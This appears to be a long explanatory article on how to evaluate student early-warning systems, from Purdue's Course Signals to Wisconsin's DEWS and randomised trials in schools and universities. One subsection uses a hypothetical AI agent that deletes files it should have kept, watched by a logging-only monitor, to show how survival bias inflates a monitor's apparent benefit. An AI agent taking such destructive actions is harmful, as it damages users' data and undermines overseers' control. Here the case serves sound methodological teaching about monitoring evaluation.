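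Essa had asked Purdue to give other researchers as much data as possible. Pistilli said he was willing to discuss it, but that open access could violate students' privacy. e-Literate's *Purdue's Non-Answer on Course Signals* replied that testing the retention claim required only overall outcomes, which are easy to make anonymous. This seems right. Purdue could have grouped students each semester by course load and number of Signals courses so far, then published the size of each group and how many of its students returned. It could have merged any group small enough to identify someone.

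The researchers may not have been free to say more. They were university staff rather than faculty, and e-Literate later reported that they needed their employer's permission to respond. Its sources said Purdue's leaders knew about the dispute and decided not to reply. By 2015 everyone who had worked on the project had left. One former Purdue employee, commenting on e-Literate, called many of the criticisms necessary but declined to discuss the recent developments directly.

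John Whitmer, who had often cited the research, defended Purdue in a comment on Caulfield's explainer. As he remembered it, Purdue had not sought publicity. A television report had brought dozens of calls, and the university had then turned to a commercial firm to install Signals elsewhere. Caulfield replied that using research to sell a product brings extra obligations. Doug Clow of the Open University added that the paper had almost certainly been peer reviewed before it was presented at a 2012 conference. If so, the reviewers had missed the problem too.

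The critics could not settle the matter either, because they never had individual student records. Caulfield guessed that a proper analysis would find a positive effect well below 21%, partly because most things that schools try have some effect. His guess is reasonable, but Purdue's data support it no better than they support the original claim. The effect could also be harmful. Someone at an analytics company who admired Signals, but called the 21% claim "a significant stretch at best", worried in an Inside Higher Ed essay that a red light might convince a student who already felt out of place to leave.

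e-Literate's *Instructure DIG and Student Early Warning Systems*, written several years later, put the position accurately: there was proof neither for nor against a long-term benefit. The critics had not refuted the better grades in Signals courses, but better grades need not keep students enrolled. As Caulfield pointed out, low marks are sometimes a symptom of money problems or trouble at home, and raising the marks leaves those problems where they were.

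### The same error with an AI monitor

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs an AI agent on 1,000 tasks that should each take ten steps. In 200 of the runs, the agent does something harmful, such as deleting files it should have kept, and the run ends after four steps. The other 800 runs finish. At each step, a monitor has a 25% chance of checking what the agent is doing. The monitor only writes to a log, so it cannot prevent an incident.

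These are the same numbers as for the students, so the results are too. Of the runs with no checks, 58% end in an incident, compared with 36% of those with one check and 8% of those with two or more. Runs with incidents have fewer checks because the incidents end them early. A developer who plotted incidents against checks would see a strong dose-response pattern and might wrongly conclude that more frequent monitoring made the agent safer.

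Serious incidents should be much rarer than this, but the bias would remain. If only 2 runs in 1,000 ended in an incident, with everything else unchanged, the incident rate would be about 1.1% for runs with no checks and 0.07% for runs with two or more. The unchecked runs would look 16 times as dangerous, compared with about seven times in the first example.

Dividing the number of checks by the length of the run doesn't remove the false benefit. A run with no checks has zero checks per step however long it lasted, so the group of unchecked runs stays the same, with too many short runs in it. The developer could instead count only the checks in the first three steps, which every run completes, and then see which runs had an incident later. The incident rate would be 20% whether a run had received no checks, one, or more. Comparing runs at the same step, according to whether the monitor had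 checked them by then, would also remove the false benefit.

The timing of checks can also distort the results. Many developers would want a monitor to check an agent more often once it starts behaving oddly. Troubled runs would then get extra checks, which could hide a real benefit or even make the monitor appear to cause incidents. If the monitor can also stop runs, a run it stops at step four is as short as one that an incident ends there. The developer would have to decide how to count the stopped run without knowing whether it would have gone wrong.

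## Adjusted records and comparisons at a cut-off

Correcting the timing of a comparison does not remove the other differences between users and non-users. Researchers who cannot assign students at random often try to remove these differences through statistical adjustment, by comparing students with similar records. If an early warning system has a fixed cut-off, they can also compare students just above and just below it.

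### Adjusting for recorded differences

*From prediction to impact* (Dawson, Jovanović and colleagues, 2017) evaluates a 2012–2014 pilot programme that aimed to keep students enrolled. A predictive model flagged 1,868 of 11,160 students as academically at risk, and the programme provided early help with their studies. Common statistical methods showed a small positive association between this help and staying enrolled. A mixed-effects model, which explained over 99% of the variation in the data, showed no effect.

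Researchers use mixed-effects models when their records come in clusters, such as students on the same course or several records of the same student. A simple version is

outcome = b × help + recorded traits + cluster baseline + error

Here "help" is 1 for students who received it and 0 for the rest, and b is its effect, which this version assumes is the same for everyone. The baseline varies from cluster to cluster, and the model pulls a small cluster's baseline towards the average because a handful of students is weak evidence that a course is unusual.

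Separate baselines can change the result a lot. Suppose two courses have 200 students each, and the help has no effect. In one course, 90% of students stay and 150 receive help. In the other, 80% stay and 50 receive help. Overall, 87.5% of the helped students stay, compared with 82.5% of the others, because most of the helped students were on the course with the higher retention rate. Comparing students only with others on their own course removes the gap. Something like this may explain why the small benefit disappeared.

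The 99% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model with very many baselines can fit almost any set of outcomes without showing what caused them. Such a model may also leave little variation for estimating the effect of the help. So the apparent benefit depended on the choice of method, but the help could still have done some good.

No such model can adjust for a trait that nobody recorded. In the simplest case, the resulting error is

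bias = (effect of the trait on the outcome) × (difference in how common the trait is)

If determined students are 20 percentage points more likely to stay, and 45% of the helped students but 30% of the others are determined, help that has no effect will appear to raise retention by 20 × 0.15 = 3 points. Dawson and colleagues concluded that researchers need more data on individual differences. Such data would be useful, but universities rarely record determination or trouble at home.

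Adjustment can also make a benefit appear. *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) covers students who started ninth grade, the first year of high school, between 2007 and 2017. Before adjustment for the kind of student or school, students whose records a school had loaded into the state's system were 0.9 points more likely to graduate than other students, a gap that chance could explain. After adjustment, with a separate baseline for each school, the gap was 3 points, too large to attribute to chance. Schools that adopted the system tended to serve poorer areas, so the raw comparison may have hidden a real benefit.

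There are reasons to doubt the three-point estimate, though an effect of that size would be good for a free tool. Some schools loaded data only for the students they were interested in. Students who arrived after an upload also had no score, and a recent change of school is one of the system's warning signs, so the unscored group may have contained more students who were likely to leave. Comparisons of whole schools, which don't depend on which students staff chose to load, gave smaller estimates. The estimate was 0.8 points for schools that loaded data several times a year and 0.4 points, which could be due to chance, for schools that used the system at all. In a survey, 39% of participating schools reported using no data when they intervened with students, although only 23% of the 154 people contacted replied. Clausen and colleagues warn against reading the estimates as causal.

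### How a cut-off creates a fair comparison

Suppose a school labels students high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating is below 78.5%. A student at 78.4% and a student at 78.6% are practically the same, but only the first gets the label. Researchers can therefore compare students just below the cut-off with students just above it, a design called regression discontinuity. If those just below graduate more often, the label is the likely reason.

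Few students fall within a tenth of a point of any cut-off, so researchers choose a wider band on each side. They fit one line to the outcomes of students below the cut-off and another to the outcomes of students above it. The gap between the two lines at the cut-off is their estimate of

effect at the cut-off = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | score = cut-off]

where Y(1) and Y(0) are now a student's outcomes with and without the label. A wider band includes more students and so reduces the noise, but it also brings in students who are less alike, and a straight line may no longer fit them well.

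Comparing students at the cut-off has a great advantage over adjustment, because researchers don't need to measure determination or home life, provided that neither jumps at the cut-off. The comparison fails if somebody can move chosen students across the line, as when a teacher alters a mark to get a favourite pupil into tutoring, or if another programme starts at the same score. Researchers can partly check for such problems by looking for an unusually large number of students just to one side of the cut-off, and by comparing the recorded traits of students on both sides. The design suits any program that acts on a score, including an AI monitor.

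### The estimate from Wisconsin

In 2011 Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) asked for $20 million to send to struggling districts. The governor instead cut nearly $800 million from school funding, and in 2012 the department began piloting its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) as a substitute for the money it had requested, according to *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, in which the technology news site The Markup summarises its investigation.

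DEWS used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, attendance, discipline, family income and race, to estimate each student's chance of graduating on time. Each score had a margin of error, which was about three points for most students. DEWS labeled students high-risk if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, low-risk if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate-risk otherwise. For most students, the high-risk label therefore applied to scores below about 75.5.

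Perdomo and colleagues compared these labels with what happened to about 215,000 eighth-graders, who were roughly 13 or 14 when they received them.

| Label | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 83% | nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| High risk | 11% | just under 70% |

The system clearly sorted students by risk. A randomly chosen student who graduated on time had a higher score than a randomly chosen student who didn't about 80% of the time. To find out whether the high-risk label helped students, the researchers looked at those whose score plus margin fell within one point of 78.5, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. This group had 1,888 students, less than 1% of the total.

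The label appeared to raise on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from −2.0 to 11.6. Moving from low to moderate risk appeared to add 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. The researchers found no bunching of students on either side of the cut-off, and the two groups had similar attendance, family income and other traits.

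Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so roughly 7,000 a year would be high-risk. If the label had the same effect on all of them, an effect of 4.8 points would mean about 340 more graduates a year. The top of the interval would mean over 800 more, and the bottom about 140 fewer. A state would want to keep a system with either of the first two results and scrap one with the last, but the study was too small to rule out any of the three. It would have needed about 7,000 students near the cut-off, nearly four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of five points.

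Perdomo and colleagues note that a 75% interval, from about 1 to 9 points, excludes zero. This is mild evidence in favour of the label, but one in four such intervals misses the true value. The estimate also changed with the width of the band, to 5.7 points at half the width and 2.4 at double the width. At a higher confidence level, the intervals for all three widths included zero, so the researchers' conclusion holds at each width, but the estimate of about five points is less reliable than it looks.

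The researchers also tried a different test. If the labels had changed what happened to students, knowing a student's DEWS score and label should help to predict graduation, even for someone who already had all the information used to produce them. Adding the score and label made practically no difference to the predictions. However, the test relies on small, accidental changes in the model from year to year, which may not have been enough to reveal an effect.

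### What the cut-off leaves out

Even a precise estimate would apply only to students near the cut-off, who had a fairly good chance of graduating. A student with a score of 30 might benefit far more from meeting a counsellor, or might need much more help than a meeting could provide.

The comparison also tested the effect of one label against another, not the effect of having DEWS, since staff could see the scores of students on both sides. A counsellor who read the scores and ignored the labels might have helped many students without creating any jump at 78.5. Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* told schools they could use a different threshold, and any benefit at a school that did so would have appeared elsewhere. The department also replaced each year's preliminary scores with later ones. This changed the labels of very few students,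 but they were probably close to the cut-off, where a changed label would blur the comparison.

These problems could hide a benefit, but limited staff time could exaggerate one. If the label leads a counsellor to give more time to students just below the line and less to those just above, the graduation rate might rise by two percentage points in the first group and fall by two in the second. The study would then find an effect of four points, although no more students graduated in total.

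It is also unclear how many schools acted on the labels. About two-thirds of districts logged on each year, but only 38% of the 80 districts that answered The Markup's informal survey said they used the predictions. Sara Croney, a district superintendent, told the site, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" Perdomo and colleagues suggest that a lack of guidance and resources may be one reason the estimated effect is small and uncertain, though they note that the department organised training.

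### False alarms and race

The Markup reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. This is close to Perdomo and colleagues' finding that almost 70% of high-risk students graduated. They still call the sorting accurate, because high-risk students failed to graduate on time about ten times as often as low-risk students. Their rounded figures give the high-risk label a recall of about 50% and a false positive rate of about 8%.

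Calling these alerts "wrong" is also harsh, because the label meant that a student's estimated chance of graduating was below about 75%. Many labelled students would have graduated even if every score had been accurate. But the scores were too pessimistic. For instance, white students with a score of around 35 graduated about 80% of the time.

Timely help from the school could account for some of these false alarms, but not most of them. Even if the label had raised the graduation rate by 12 percentage points, the top of the interval, about 58% of high-risk students would still have graduated without it.

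Todd Feathers, who reported the story for The Markup, said in PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (2023) that the researchers had found no impact on graduation rates. The interval doesn't support a statement that firm. In *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, his colleague García Mathewson (2023) wrote, more carefully, that the researchers couldn't rule out an increase of zero.

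The Markup found that DEWS was wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic students than about White students, but Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores were more accurate for non-White students. Both findings can be true, because there is more than one way to count errors. The numbers below are invented, but the overall graduation rates are close to Wisconsin's.

| | White students | Black students |
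|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled high-risk | 60 | 400 |
| Labelled high-risk but graduated | 45 | 200 |
| All graduates | 940 | 750 |
| Share of high-risk labels that were wrong | 75% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 27% |

In this example, a high-risk label is more likely to be correct if the student is Black. But a Black student who will graduate is more than five times as likely to be labelled high-risk, because so many more Black students are labelled.

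The more accurate scores could also put non-White students at a disadvantage. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White students scored around 35 and non-White students around 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would reach the White students first, even though both groups were equally likely to graduate.

Which of these problems matters more depends on what the label does. Being further down the list hurts non-White students if the label brings useful help, while being labelled so often hurts them if it mainly brings stigma, as some students told The Markup they feared. The estimate at the cut-off is too uncertain to show which effect the label has.

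The uncertainty also matters legally. García Mathewson quotes Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group, as saying that American governments may use race only in a way "narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. Preventing dropout is such an interest, but a system that doesn't prevent it is hard to justify on those grounds. An inconclusive study is therefore a bigger problem for a state that uses race in its scores than for one that doesn't.

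The department rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, told The Markup that the analysis was not racist but "math that reflects our systems". She said the education system was systemically racist, which was why the state needed tools like DEWS. She also said the reporters had fundamentally misunderstood how the system worked, but did not explain what they had got wrong. The department gave PBS Wisconsin a fuller answer, saying that it shared the concern about labels but that schools had to identify students to direct help to them.

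In October 2023 Wisconsin DPI withdrew the data from schools. It told districts that it was pausing DEWS and a related system to explore tools that would meet the current needs of staff and students, and it did not mention the study or the dispute over race. In August 2026 the data were still unavailable, and the department was evaluating the future of both systems.

### Choosing schools instead of students

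Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin never needed individual scores to direct its help. They trained two models on 80% of the students and tested them on the remaining 40,000 or so. One model used all the available information, while the other used only facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, year-group size and local income. The second model therefore gave the same score to all students with the same school and district data. Each model picked the 11% of students it rated least likely to graduate. Of the students the full model picked, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those the school-based model picked.

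Suppose that help raises the chance of graduating by five percentage points for any student whose chance is below 95%. Both groups are well below that, so helping either group of about 4,400 students would produce about 220 more graduates. The full model's better predictions would not increase that number.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that help works equally well for everyone who isn't already very likely to graduate. Suppose instead that one in ten students who wouldn't graduate without help would graduate with it. The full model's group contains more of these students, so helping that group would produce about 172 extra graduates, compared with 141 for the school-based group. But the school-based group could also benefit more, because its students had better attendance and test scores and so may have been easier to help. We can't tell which model identifies the better group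 to help without knowing which students the help works for.

A practical advantage of school-based targeting is that a state can respond with smaller classes or better buildings as well as help for individuals. Its main drawback is that it misses struggling students in successful districts. In the test, about 10% of students had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but were outside the school-based high-risk group. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students attend better-resourced schools, whose staff are more likely to have time for them.

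The argument also depends on how much Wisconsin's schools differ from one another. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools produce 10% of its dropouts, and students within a school tend to have similar prospects. In Philadelphia, by contrast, students within the same district differed widely, and those with no warning flags were far more likely to graduate than those with all four. A counsellor there would have lost a great deal by treating every student's risk as the same. Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying their result to places like New York City.

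### Absence alerts in Pasco County

Yusuf Canbolat's study of absence, in which only better-off students benefited, also used regression discontinuity. It covered the 2020–21 and 2021–22 school years in Pasco County, Florida, a district of more than 80,000 students. The system there simply counted absences. It flagged a student as "at risk" after seven and "off track" after 18. Each flag prompted teachers and social workers to contact the family and stress the importance of attendance.

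Canbolat found no effect at either cut-off for students as a whole, according to Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research. Among better-off students, however, the system reduced chronic absence at the 18-day cut-off. CEEP's *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024), a policy brief from Indiana University, reports a reduction of 1.3 percentage points, or 22%, which implies a starting rate of about 5.9%. The Harvard account gives the same starting rate but a larger fall of about a third, to 4.0%.

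A benefit in one subgroup warrants some caution when the overall result is null. Two cut-offs and two income groups gave four chances to find an effect. If the alerts did nothing and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one falsely significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The Wisconsin estimates point in the same direction, at 2.8 points for low-income students (those eligible for free or reduced-price lunches) and 4.8 points overall, but they are much too imprecise to confirm the pattern.

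A count of absences is also a less secure cut-off than a DEWS score. Hardly anyone in Wisconsin could have worked out how to move a student's score from 78.4 to 78.6, but a parent can easily keep track of absences. If attentive families make sure that their children stop at 17, students on the two sides of the cut-off will differ in more than the alert. Chronic absence also begins at about 18 days, so other measures may start at the same point.

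Still, a phone call might work for some families and not others. Teachers and social workers in Canbolat's focus groups mentioned unstable housing and illness in the family, which a reminder about attendance cannot fix.

The number of alerts was also a problem. Over the two years, 28% of students were "at risk" and another 16% were "off track", or around 35,000 students in a district of that size. In KQED's *Early warning systems fall short in combating absenteeism at school*, Hedy Chang, who runs Attendance Works, a nonprofit that helps schools improve attendance, said that many schools have only one or two social workers who work on attendance. When nearly half the students in a school have a problem, she said, handling them case by case isn't practical, and the school needs measures that reach everyone.

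## Randomised trials of student alerts

If a lottery decides which students or schools get an alert system, researchers don't have to measure how determined the students are or how well the schools are run, because both groups should have about the same mix. The selection effect that distorted Purdue's retention figures is therefore zero on average. The groups in a single trial can still differ by chance, but large groups rarely differ much, and the confidence interval allows for these differences.

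### The intention-to-treat effect

People don't always get what the lottery assigned to them. A counsellor may ignore the alerts, or a student may not pick up the phone. It is tempting to leave these cases out, but students who answer a call from their university are probably keener than those who don't, so leaving them out would bring the selection effect back. Researchers therefore compare everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other:

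intention-to-treat effect = E[Y | assigned to the intervention] − E[Y | assigned to the comparison]

This is the effect of trying to deliver the intervention, failures included. A school deciding whether to adopt a system needs this number, provided that its own staff would deliver the system about as well. For students who actually receive the intervention, the effect may be larger. If assignment makes a difference only through receiving the intervention, then

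effect of receiving it = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share receiving it in the intervention group − share receiving it in the comparison group)

If 40% of students answer a call and nobody in the comparison group gets one, an intention-to-treat effect of two percentage points means an effect of five points for those who answered.

Random assignment does not solve every problem with a trial. A trial that lasts one term cannot measure effects on graduation. If the comparison schools already do much the same thing as the schools being tested, the trial measures only the effect of the small difference between the two groups. A trial with many outcomes, like a study with many subgroups, can easily produce a statistically significant result by chance, so careful researchers name their main outcomes in advance.

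### A warning system in 73 high schools

Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, tested the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS) in three Midwestern states. They randomly assigned 37 high schools to use it in 2014–15 and 36 to carry on as usual for a year before adopting it. The schools had 37,671 students in their first or second year. In each EWIMS school, a dedicated team was supposed to follow a seven-step process that included identifying at-risk students, assigning them to interventions and following their progress.

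| Outcome after one year | EWIMS schools | Control schools | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronically absent | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | No |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% | No |
| Too few credits to graduate in four years | 14% | 14% | No |

Among the 18,634 students in the EWIMS schools, these gaps amount to about 750 fewer who were chronically absent and 930 fewer who failed a course. Mean GPA was also significantly higher, at 2.98 compared with 2.87, in an additional analysis that used the full range of grades.

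Two significant results out of five are hard to explain by luck alone. If EWIMS had no effect and the five outcomes were independent, the chance of two or more significant results would be about 2%. The actual chance would be higher because absence and course failure tend to go together.

The number of students also makes the trial look larger than it was. The lottery assigned whole schools, and students at one school share teachers, rules and a local economy. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of students by

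design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of students per school and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between schools. The trial had about 516 students per school. If ρ were 5%, the design effect would be about 27, and the trial would carry as much information as one that assigned 1,400 students individually. That is just about enough to detect a four-point fall in chronic absence, but a fall of one or two points in suspensions could easily have escaped notice.

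The control schools adopted EWIMS a year later, so the randomised comparison ended well before most of the students were due to graduate. Faria and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows whether improving these warning signs improves graduation, since the research linking the two is correlational. Their results give some reason for doubt, as fewer students failed a course but the share who were short of credits stayed the same. TASO's *Learning analytics (post-entry)* describes a similar pattern in a randomised trial by Hellings and Haelermans, where a dashboard and weekly emails raised programming students' scores on quizzes and online exercises, but not on the final exam.

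### Why did absence fall?

It is unclear how EWIMS produced its gains. Schools with EWIMS were more likely than control schools to report having an early warning system and a dedicated team, but they did not review their data more often or differ in the number and type of interventions they offered. Only two schools carried out the full model to a moderate or high standard, and eight gave up on it during the year, according to *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*, a summary by REL Midwest, the research laboratory that ran the study. Staff had trouble importing data, some left, and few had time for the full process.

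AIR's *New Study Shows Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System Helps Get Students* quotes the principal investigator, Jessica Heppen, who was encouraged that schools with limited implementation "still achieved better results for students". The result is a reason to think fuller implementation might help more only if the programme's seven steps caused the gains, which is uncertain because most schools hardly carried them out.

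Schools with EWIMS may have offered the same interventions to better-chosen students, or offered them sooner, which a count of interventions would miss. Teachers who knew that a team was watching attendance may also have followed up with absent students themselves without recording it.

Another possibility is that the records changed more than the students did. EWIMS used absence and course failure as warning signs, and the trial also used them as outcomes. A school that watches attendance closely may correct mistakes in its registers, and a teacher who knows that a failing grade will trigger an alert may hesitate to fail a student. There is no direct evidence that either happened, but an outcome that staff don't record themselves, such as a state exam score, would have been more convincing.

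The finding that schools did nothing different is weak because it rests on 73 schools rather than thousands of students. If about half of all schools follow some practice, it would have to be around 23 percentage points more common in one group for the difference to be significant. EWIMS schools could therefore have done noticeably more for their students without the researchers detecting it. This seems the simplest explanation, though it doesn't show which activities helped. Comparing the two schools that delivered EWIMS well with the other 35 wouldn't show that either, since schools that can manage a demanding programme probably differ in other ways.

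Evidence for ESSA, a website that rates American school programmes, gives the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS) its "strong" rating on the basis of this one study, with an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The trial provides much better evidence than Purdue had. But a school that adopts EWIMS because of the rating cannot tell which parts to keep if staff run out of time, as they did in the trial.

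### A similar programme in 41 schools

*An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019) tested a comparable package in 41 high schools in one state. Each treatment school received a half-time staff member, who gave a team of colleagues data on ninth-graders' attendance, behaviour and courses, and helped them plan a response. This person and visiting support staff cost about $44,000 per school each year, according to IES, the US government's education research agency. Comparison schools received $5,000 a year and carried on as usual.

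The researchers had named two main outcomes in advance, the attendance rate and the percentage of course credits earned. The programme had no significant effect on either. On the secondary outcomes, students in treatment schools were significantly less likely to be chronically absent, but no less likely to fail courses.

Chronic absence can fall while average attendance hardly changes. If 4% of students cut their absences from 11% of school days to 9%, the chronic absence rate falls by four percentage points, but average attendance rises by only 0.08 points. The fall in chronic absence was a secondary result, so it would deserve little weight on its own. But Faria and colleagues had found the same thing in different schools, which makes luck a less likely explanation. It is less clear whether a few extra days at school help these students much.

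Mac Iver and colleagues suggest that the programme made little difference because the comparison schools were already doing similar things. This is plausible, given that half of American high schools had an early warning system by 2014–15. The trial is therefore little evidence of how such a programme would affect a school that ignored warning signs. It suggests that a school already monitoring its ninth-graders would get only a modest improvement for an extra $44,000 a year.

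### Scores for counsellors and messages from instructors

*Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (Plak and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial at a large Dutch university in which student counsellors received information about individual students' risk. The system accurately predicted which first-year students were at risk, but counselling with its help did not reduce dropout or improve academic performance. The researchers suggest that counsellors may also need feedback they can act on and recommendations about what to do.

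This resembles the imaginary school where the predictor is perfect but the phone calls are useless. However, the trial tested only what the risk information added to the counsellors' work, so the counselling itself may have helped many students.

The Open Academic Analytics Initiative ran the nearest thing to a controlled test of Course Signals, with one intervention modelled on Purdue's messages. In *Early Alert of Academically At-Risk Students*, Jayaprakash, Moody and colleagues (2014) trained a model on records from Marist College, where it had a recall of about 84% and a false positive rate of about 13%. In 2012 they used it at two Californian community colleges and two historically Black universities, with 3,176 students in all.

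Three times a semester, instructors received a list of students at risk and decided whom to email. In some course sections, the email offered advice on how to improve. In others, it invited students to an online support site with study materials and mentors. Students in the control sections received no message.

TASO reports that treated students earned grades 6% higher than control students, and it calls the study a randomised trial. Jayaprakash and colleagues describe assigning whole sections to the three groups, usually with the same instructor teaching one section in each, so it is unclear how much of the assignment was random. Sharing an instructor makes the sections more alike, but the instructors knew which students were supposed to receive help and presumably marked their work.

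At-risk students in the treatment groups were also more likely to withdraw from the course. The researchers speculated that these students preferred leaving to failing. Withdrawing early may be sensible for someone who would otherwise fail, but the additional withdrawals make the rise in grades harder to interpret, because students who withdraw have no final grade.

Suppose that, of 100 flagged students, 20 are heading for a mark of 30 and 80 for a mark of 70, so their average is 62. If a warning persuades ten of the weaker students to withdraw and does nothing else, the average for the remaining 90 is 65.6, about 6% higher, although nobody has learned any more. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the withdrawals come after it. The researchers could avoid the problem by measuring the share of students who pass out of all those who started the course, which would not rise in this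 example.

### Adding a phone call to an email

In autumn 2022, two English universities tested whether phoning students with low engagement worked better than emailing them. TASO, a British centre for research on access to higher education and student success, commissioned both trials. Its *Using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions* (2024) notes that Britain had almost no causal evidence on such alerts.

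Nottingham Trent University's software raises an alert when a first-year student shows no sign of activity, such as logging in, entering a building or borrowing a book, for ten days of term. For students in later years, the limit is 14 days. After a first alert, one group received an email telling them to expect a call, and staff then tried up to twice to phone them. The other group received an email inviting them to request a call. TASO's *Learning analytics Randomised controlled trials (Nottingham Trent University)* (2023) gives results for the 2,207 students who triggered an alert.

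In the phone group, 41% of students answered a call, compared with 3% in the email group. But the phone group's engagement over the next ten days was just 0.02 higher than the email group's on a scale from 1 to 5, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.08. Both groups attended about one in seven timetabled sessions, and 41% of each group later triggered another alert that term.

This is a fairly precise null result for a policy of calling everyone, but the estimate is less precise for the calls students answered. Dividing the effect by the 38-point difference in the share who answered gives about 0.06 per answered call, with the top of the interval at about 0.2, which might be large enough to be worthwhile. The rating is also coarse, so a student could do a little more work and stay in the lowest category.

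The university's ethics approval required staff to phone students in the email group if they triggered a second alert. By the start of the next term, many of these students had therefore been phoned too, so the trial was comparing an immediate call with a later one for many students. TASO sensibly also measured engagement in the first ten days, before a second alert was possible.

In the email group, 8.7% of students triggered an alert, compared with 7.8% of the phone group. The university had assigned all 26,667 students in advance, and its treatment of the two groups should not have differed until the first alert. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about 1 in 100 trials. The flagged students in the two groups had similar recorded traits, so the results are probably sound, but assigning students when they triggered an alert would have been cleaner. TASO has since urged developers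 to build random assignment into their software.

TASO's *Learner analytics Randomised Controlled Trial (Sheffield Hallam University)* (2023) covers 514 flagged students. All of them received an email listing sources of support, and half also received a text message and a phone call. By week 9, 58% of the engagement scores in each group were red, the worst category. The estimated difference between the groups was 0.3 percentage points, with an interval from about −4 to 5. For students who answered the phone, the estimate was 0.5 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some of the calls took place during week 9, too late to affect that result much.

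Students liked the calls. Some told the universities that a call made them feel "the university cared", and in an earlier pilot at Sheffield Hallam only 6% said the call was no use at all. Kindness has some value in itself, but students didn't engage more with their courses as a result.

Neither trial had an untreated group, so neither shows that the email had no effect. At Nottingham Trent, average engagement in the email group rose from 1.78 just after the alert to 2.28 early in the next term. The email might have caused some of that rise, but the engagement of students who had done nothing for ten days could hardly fall further, and many would have come back without any message. TASO therefore recommends testing the email against no intervention. An AI developer who compared blocking flagged answers with warning users, but left no flagged cases alone, would face the same uncertainty.

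### Alerts compared with no alerts

Two of the three trials in TASO's *Improving student wellbeing using analytics* (2026) included students who received no alert. At the University of Staffordshire, 2,277 first-year students took part, and 660 of them fell below 60% attendance at one of three checks. Of these 660, only the treatment group received a phone notification with links to support services, though tutors could still contact students in the control group.

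The notifications had no significant effect. Attendance in the second week afterwards was 33.7% in the treatment group and 32.9% in the control group, a difference of 0.8 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.2. TASO's *Analytics for Wellbeing Trials (University of Staffordshire)* (2026) reports that students in the treatment group were also no more likely to use support services. A data error meant that some students never received their second notification, so the true effect may be a little larger. The trial doesn't rule out a gain of three points, which would be welcome from an automatic message.

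Northumbria University randomised the way it identified students at risk. It used a wellbeing survey for one group of 4,367 students and a model that predicted who would stay at university for another group of the same size. Students at risk in either group received an email about support, and the others received a general email. A control group of 4,388 received nothing. Neither method led more students to refer themselves for support, and there was no evidence that either changed the number who withdrew. But only about 1,100 of the 8,734 students in the two email groups were at risk, so a modest benefit to them would be hard to detect in an average across everyone.

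The two methods also identified mostly different students. TASO (2026) found that of the 3,093 students at risk by either measure, only 261 were at risk by both. A model may accurately predict who will leave and still be a poor way to find people who need wellbeing support. Many of the students it identifies might benefit more from help with coursework or money.

The third trial, at the University of East Anglia, compared a 100-word email with the usual 700-word one among about 1,200 students with low attendance. Of those sent the shorter email, 28% clicked to confirm that they had read it, compared with 8% of those sent the longer one. The shorter email did not improve attendance.

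### What the trials randomised

| What differed between the groups | Where | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole package | 73 high schools | Less chronic absence and course failure |
| The whole package | 41 high schools | No effect on main outcomes, less chronic absence |
| Whether counsellors saw risk information | Dutch university | No effect on dropout or grades |
| The source of the risk score, and whether students got an email | Northumbria | No effect on seeking support |
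| Whether flagged students got an alert | Staffordshire | No effect on attendance or logins |
| Whether instructors emailed flagged students | Four American colleges | Higher grades, more withdrawals |
| The response to an alert | Nottingham Trent, Sheffield Hallam | No gain from adding a call |
| The wording of the email | East Anglia | More clicks, no effect on attendance |

The clearest gains came from packages that put a team of adults in a school, while trials of a score, a notification or a call on its own mostly found no gains. This doesn't show that only the adults matter, because the trials also involved different kinds of students. The package trials involved American teenagers, and most of the others involved European university students, who are older and whom staff see less often. The two kinds of intervention weren't randomly assigned across these groups, so a comparison across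 the trials has the same weakness as Purdue's comparison of users and non-users.

A trial of a package, such as the 73-school trial or a later one at eleven American universities, can show that the package works but not which part is responsible. To separate the parts, researchers could assign schools to four groups, with a team, risk scores, both or neither. If schools with only a team did as well as schools with both, the scores would add nothing, however accurate they were. None of the trials in the table used this design. It would need many more schools than a simple comparison, especially to find out whether scores help more when a team is there to use them.

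## Replication at eleven universities and reviews of the field

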